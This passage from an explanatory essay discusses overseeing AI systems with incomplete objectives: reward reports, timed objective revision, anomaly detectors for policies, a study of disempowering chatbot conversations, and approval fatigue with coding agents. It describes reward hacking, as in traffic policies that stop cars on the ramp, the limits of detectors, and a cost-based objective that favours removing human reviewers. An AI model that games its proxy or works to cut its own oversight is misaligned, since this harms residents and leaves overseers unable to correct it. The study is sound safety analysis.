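Oversight metrics are the most useful part for this problem. Designers leave them out of the reward but must explain why, and why someone should still monitor them. The trigger for an early review can also deal with gradual change. The ride service never loses 10 percent of its riders in one month, but after two months it is 11 percent below its starting level.

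Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for several systems, including BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022. The BlenderBot 3 report includes questions about which outputs would make the designers take the chatbot offline, who can veto its public use, and how the designers measure performance, possibly by conversation length. Average conversation length has the same flaw as the ride service's rating, because it can rise when people who dislike the chatbot stop using it.

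The paper offers a format and examples but doesn't test whether reward reports prevent harm. A report also can't make designers consider trips if they overlooked them. But it would let a later reader see that the objective ignored trips and who was responsible.

### Revising the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem shows attributes omitted from the objective falling to their minimum, but they also proved that regular revision can make people better off even if every version of the objective is incomplete. In their scheme, a person looks at the state of the world at fixed intervals and gives the system a new objective, keeps the old one or switches the system off.

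Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because it might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. They therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces omitted attributes only to free resources for the proxy. The person then chooses attributes by their sensitivity:

sensitivity = utility added per extra unit ÷ budget used per extra unit

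If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, and values them as people do, any small enough improvement in it also raises true utility.

In the earlier two-attribute case, activity x and output p must satisfy x² + p² ≤ 100, and the true value is x + p. The sensitivities are 1/(2x) and 1/(2p), so the scarcer attribute is the more sensitive. Suppose the town starts with 9 of activity and 4.36 of output, worth 13.4, and the reviser tells the system to raise output. If the next review comes when output reaches 7, activity is 7.14 and the total is 14.1, almost exactly the maximum. If a faster system has already raised output to 9.9 by then, activity is down to 1.41 and the total is 11.3, worse than at the start. The reviser can then switch the proxy to activity, but the system may overshoot in the other direction.

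If reviews are frequent enough, the guarantee lasts until the attributes in the proxy and the most sensitive attribute outside it are equally sensitive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the process reaches the best feasible state if the system can hold every omitted attribute constant between reviews and the proxy always includes the most and least sensitive attributes. These results assume that the marginal utility of each attribute never increases as the attribute grows.

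The proofs assume a reviser who sees the whole state of the world, including human activity, and knows which attributes matter most at that moment. A reviser who saw only the ride service's ratings would conclude that riders were doing well and might tell the agent to cut costs next. The system must also let the reviser change its objective.

### Detecting policies that have gone wrong

Overseers who can't measure what people have lost might still notice that a system is behaving strangely. Pan and colleagues built a test of this, called Polynomaly, using the policies from their traffic and pandemic experiments. A detector gets one trusted policy, which a person has checked, and must identify the bad policies among the others without seeing the true reward.

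The three detectors run an unknown policy and compare its choices with what the trusted policy would have done in the same situations. Two average the differences over the run, using different formulas for the distance between two sets of choices. The third subtracts the smallest difference from the largest. The table gives the probability that each detector ranks a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would score 50 percent.

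| Flaw in the proxy | Average (Jensen–Shannon) | Average (Hellinger) | Range (Hellinger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic: wrong weight on one goal | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic: speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic: average speed replaces commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck: wrong weight on one goal | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
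| Pandemic: political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

In the third row's task, larger models stopped cars on the ramp, and both averaging detectors did little better than guessing. The range detector did better on that task but did poorly when the proxy measured speed only near the merge. An overseer wouldn't know in advance which detector to trust. The samples are also small. With 7 bad policies and 16 acceptable ones, a score of 52.7 percent means the detector ranked 59 of 112 pairs correctly.

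Laidlaw and colleagues later prevented the ramp failure by penalizing a similar kind of difference during training. Neither method can distinguish a harmful difference from a helpful one.

Detectors have also become good at some narrower jobs. The software blog Hyrax describes a 2026 test by Anthropic of a classifier that checks a coding agent's commands before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. But it works by inspecting commands, and when a resident decides to stay at home instead of making a trip, there may be no command to inspect.

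### Approval from people who stay

Users' ratings are also a form of oversight, and developers use them to train models. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied whether people give good ratings to conversations that might leave them worse off. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

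By their definition, a conversation disempowers people to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, shifts their value judgments away from their own values, or leads them to act against those values. Transcripts rarely reveal what someone truly values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. Anthropic's summary gives the rates of severe cases:

| Potential harm | What a severe case looks like | Rate |
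|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, appearing in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1 percent of those about software.

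This definition doesn't cover every loss of activity or options. Sharma and colleagues don't count someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. They also wouldn't count a resident who has nowhere left to walk but understands the situation and still acts on their own values. The study is therefore evidence about people handing over judgments and decisions, not about how much people do.

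The rates could be too high. A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a post about the study, objected that false alarms might be more common than the reported cases. The severe belief cases amount to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those 1,140 would be errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), written after researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR had used the same kind of tool, warns that the tool's summaries sometimes give the worst interpretation of a conversation.

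The study could also miss harm. It found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and signs of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. Sharma and colleagues think the true figures are higher, because people who regret taking an AI's advice may never come back to say so.

To study trends, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but they couldn't identify the cause. Better models may have made fewer basic errors for people to complain about, leaving other kinds of conversation as a larger share of the sample. As in the ride service, a share can change because some people stop giving feedback.

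For all three types, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But it was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

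This is a problem for training on approval because people often give ratings before they feel any regret. Suppose 100 people each send a message that an assistant wrote for them and give it a thumbs-up. If 30 later regret sending it and 3 of them return to say so, the developer sees 100 good ratings and 3 bad ones. Training on those ratings would encourage the assistant to write more such messages.

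A more direct test found a weaker effect. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then selected answers using a preference model, which scores answers during training. Anthropic had trained it to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting higher-scoring answers did not much change the share that were disempowering. Training of this kind may therefore leave the problem largely unchanged.

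Some of the labels are also debatable. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten and has a report due asks the assistant to decide what to do next. The grader counted a direct answer as disempowering, but many people would say it was the help the user wanted.

Developers could ask users for a second rating a few weeks later, which would catch some regrets but miss people who had stopped using the assistant.

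### When reviewers are a cost

The town could require a person to approve any plan that restricts people, so that the agent can't close a footpath by itself. How well this works depends on how carefully people review the plans. The best recent evidence on that comes from coding agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

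According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users reject only 3 percent of individual requests but 39 percent of plans. A low rejection rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Hyrax reports better evidence from a test with 1,053 dangerous commands, in which people caught 13.6 percent and the classifier caught 89 percent. People's catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Reviewers would probably do better with a few whole plans than with hundreds of small steps.

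Many users have stopped checking individual steps. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Speed is one reason. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users can't start a large task and walk away when they get frequent approval requests. Anthropic has since made auto mode's classifier the default reviewer for most individual and team plans, while large companies still have to choose it.

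Given the test results, that change may well make coding safer. People made the change, so it isn't an example of an AI system removing its own overseers. But it shows how quickly people give up reviewing when reviewing slows them down.

An objective based on cost or speed creates the same pressure. Suppose the town's agent proposes 200 plans a week, and each takes a reviewer 15 minutes at $40 an hour, so review costs $2,000 a week. Suppose also that 5 of the plans would each cost residents $1,000 in lost trips and missed appointments.

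| Reviewers | Weekly cost of review | Weekly loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 4 of the 5 bad plans | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Catch 13.6 percent of them, on average | $2,000 | $680 |

An objective that counts only the town's spending favors removing the reviewers in both cases, because the town's budget doesn't include the residents' losses. If the reviewers are tired, even an objective that counted those losses would favor removing the reviewers.

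Sending reviewers only the 20 plans that restrict people would reduce the cost to $200 and leave them more time for each plan. But someone would have to decide which plans count as restrictions, and an agent might not label a plan that adds a minute to every pedestrian's wait as one. The town could also pay for reviews from a fund that the agent can't use, so the agent would gain nothing by cutting reviews. But after a year of fewer injuries and hardly any complaints, the town council might conclude that the reviewers were no longer needed and cut the fund.
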